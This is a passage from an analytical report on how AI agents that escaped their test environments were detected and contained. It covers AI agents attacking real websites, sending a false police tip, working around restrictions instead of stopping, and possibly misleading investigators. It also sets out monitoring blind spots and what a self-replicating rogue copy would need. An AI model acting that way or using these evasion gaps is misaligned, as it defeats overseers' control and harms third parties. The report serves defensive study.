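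Anthropic found some of its cases only by searching old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected them. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A search this large has to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging even one transcript in a million would leave people with 481 harmless transcripts to sort from the real cases.

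On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". As with the gym booking described earlier, network records would have shown only ordinary browsing. Catching the false tip would have required knowing the model's task and that the tip was false.

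| Case | How somebody noticed | Time until then | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service | Network monitoring | 1 day | 8 days to take the service offline |
| Agents enter Hugging Face | AI review of security records | Within about 2 days | Access cut about 2 days after entry |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Alert about account activity | 11 days | 1 day for the test, 6 for the main model |
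| AISI's agents act against real targets | General network monitoring | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Claude sends a false police tip | Anthropic identified it later | About 2 months, including reporting | Nothing left to stop |

In the first four cases, ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm, which supports Zaitsev's argument that defenders should watch what agents do. But all five cases involved organisations watching their own systems, and most of those organisations had specialists in AI or security, so a typical company would probably do worse.

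### Tests with and without alarms

These delays matter more as attacks get faster. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike an earlier simulation, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in, never succeeded.

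The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If an organisation took two or three days to notice an attack, an agent working at that speed could finish well before then.

But nobody was defending the simulated network. The models also had their safeguards turned off, and a setup error gave them a head start. AISI has acknowledged similar limits in earlier simulations, which had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The results are good evidence that the models can break into such a network, but they don't show whether a security team would have caught the models.

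AISI came closer to testing this on a copy of its own research platform, which had the same alarms as the real one. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI gave models an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step way to do so for less than £150.

A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, tested on the same agents, scanned the cloud environment and had a sensor on the machines. It correctly flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to use other credentials. AISI gives no detection rate, and the exercise did not test whether anyone could respond in time.

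In another test, models were improving faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's average success rate on simulated network attacks was 100%, up from Sol's 94%, but its evasion score was 52%, up from only 51%. Astra also made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The comparison covers only two models, but it is a good reason to invest in monitoring as well as in stronger defenses against break-ins.

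### Why compute records help so little

The compute-monitoring methods described earlier probably would not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI had approved the jobs, they ran on its own chips, and they were a recognised kind of safety test, so even a perfect compute log would have contained only permitted work.

The difficulty is that inference takes the same arithmetic whether a model is writing a poem or attacking a server. It needs only the forward pass, so the 6 in the training formula becomes a 2:

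inference compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens

An attack also needs very little compute compared with training. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents' transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Suppose that each of 700 agents processed ten million tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. These figures are invented, since OpenAI has not published the size of its model. The total would be 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of the EU's training threshold.

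At 40% utilisation, the chips in the earlier examples would need about 970 chip-hours for this. A cluster of 10,000 such chips has 1.2 million chip-hours in five days, so the attack would use about 0.08% of them. Chips often work less efficiently when a model writes text, but even at a tenth of that utilisation, the share would be only 0.8%. An overseer would not notice this among normal changes in demand.

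Recomputing a model's answers would not help either, because an approved model can also write an attack. To recognise harmful use, a provider has to look at the requests and answers, or at what the agent does with its tools.

Some developers now monitor AI agents in their own tests. OpenAI says that with GPT-6 Astra it began monitoring agents' complete records, including their written reasoning, and introduced checks that can block a model before employees use it. These measures depend on the developer running the model, so they do not cover someone who runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines.

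Compute and customer records can still be useful once somebody has identified an attack. They can show which account the agents used, which machines they ran on and where else the same customer has chips. This helps a provider stop the right jobs without shutting down the whole cluster.

### What a copy still needs

An agent that escaped its developer's control completely would need somewhere to run. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Running a single copy on two ordinary eight-chip systems would draw around 26 kilowatts, about as much power as the small hidden sites that Parshall considered. The copy would also need an internet connection, and someone would have to pay for all this, knowingly or not.

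This gives defenders several places to intervene. A cloud provider can refuse a customer whose identity it can't verify, a bank can freeze an account, and an owner can reclaim a machine.

In April 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tested some of the necessary skills. It divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights, setting up the copy on new computers, and keeping it running, and tested these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task. When only the hardest version of each task was counted, it passed 50% in nine groups.

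Black and colleagues tested five models for the ability to self-replicate. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weakly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication at that time.

A Chinese study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), reached a more alarming conclusion. One open-weight model started a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and another did so in 90%. But the two studies don't really contradict each other, because copying files on a computer that researchers have provided is much easier than obtaining and paying for one.

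Both studies are now old, and their 2025 results don't establish a limit on current models. A model that can break through Zero Energy would very probably do better at many of these tasks. An agent still needs chips, but it may be able to get access to them without passing an identity check. In July, one OpenAI agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left in a public dataset. An agent could also run on a stolen cloud account, as some cryptocurrency miners do. The strength of this barrier therefore depends heavily on how well ordinary customers protect their accounts.

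Smaller models need fewer chips. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

If copies of a rogue AI did spread around the world, the remaining options would be poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, considers three: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably. The explosions and the shutdown would also do enormous collateral damage, and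 the specialised programs might themselves become hard to control. This is a strong argument for stopping an agent while it still runs on a few known machines.

### Can defenders keep up with AI of their own?

Defenders can use capable models too. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, describes three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, finding and investigating threats, and automating the response. Some evidence supports the first two. In an exercise on its own platform, AISI spent less than £1,000 on model use and found serious weaknesses, which it then fixed. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally take days.

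Attackers have also mostly relied on familiar methods. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, but none exploited new weaknesses. Organisations can therefore still prevent many attacks by fixing known weaknesses promptly, though they have less time to do it. The July agents did find new weaknesses, so this may soon change.

Attackers will probably benefit sooner, for practical reasons. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker loses little if an automated attempt fails, but a defender whose AI wrongly disconnects a hospital's server has caused the harm it was trying to prevent. Hugging Face had a different problem when the commercial models it first tried refused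 to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. It had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

AI analysis can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

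### Do several layers add up?

OpenAI's main lesson from the incident is that no single control is enough. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. If three controls each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three.

But layers can share a weakness, just as the methods for finding hidden data centres can. If one shared fault disables all three layers in 5% of attacks, the proportion of attacks that get through rises to about 5.8%, seven times as high. Adding more layers of the same kind would then hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

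OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness. OpenAI had installed it partly to limit agents' contact with the internet, and many jobs used the same password for it. Once agents had taken it over, it gave them a way to communicate, a route to the internet and a starting point for reaching other systems. Monitoring agents with a similar model may create another shared weakness, since the monitor and the agents may make the same mistakes.

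OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In a test after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These preliminary results come from the company's own tests, but they suggest that customers have more protection than the July environment did. They also mean that developers test their most capable models with some of the strongest protections off, so test environments need especially good containment.

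The people who respond to alerts can be a shared weakness too. More sensors would not have changed the decision of 27 June if they had all reported to the same staff, who already had an innocent explanation. An organisation could avoid this by setting certain alerts to stop the job before staff investigate, as Anthropic's classifier does. In a test, a false alarm would mean only some lost work. The same rule would be much harder to accept for a model that runs a company's customer service or helps operate a power grid.
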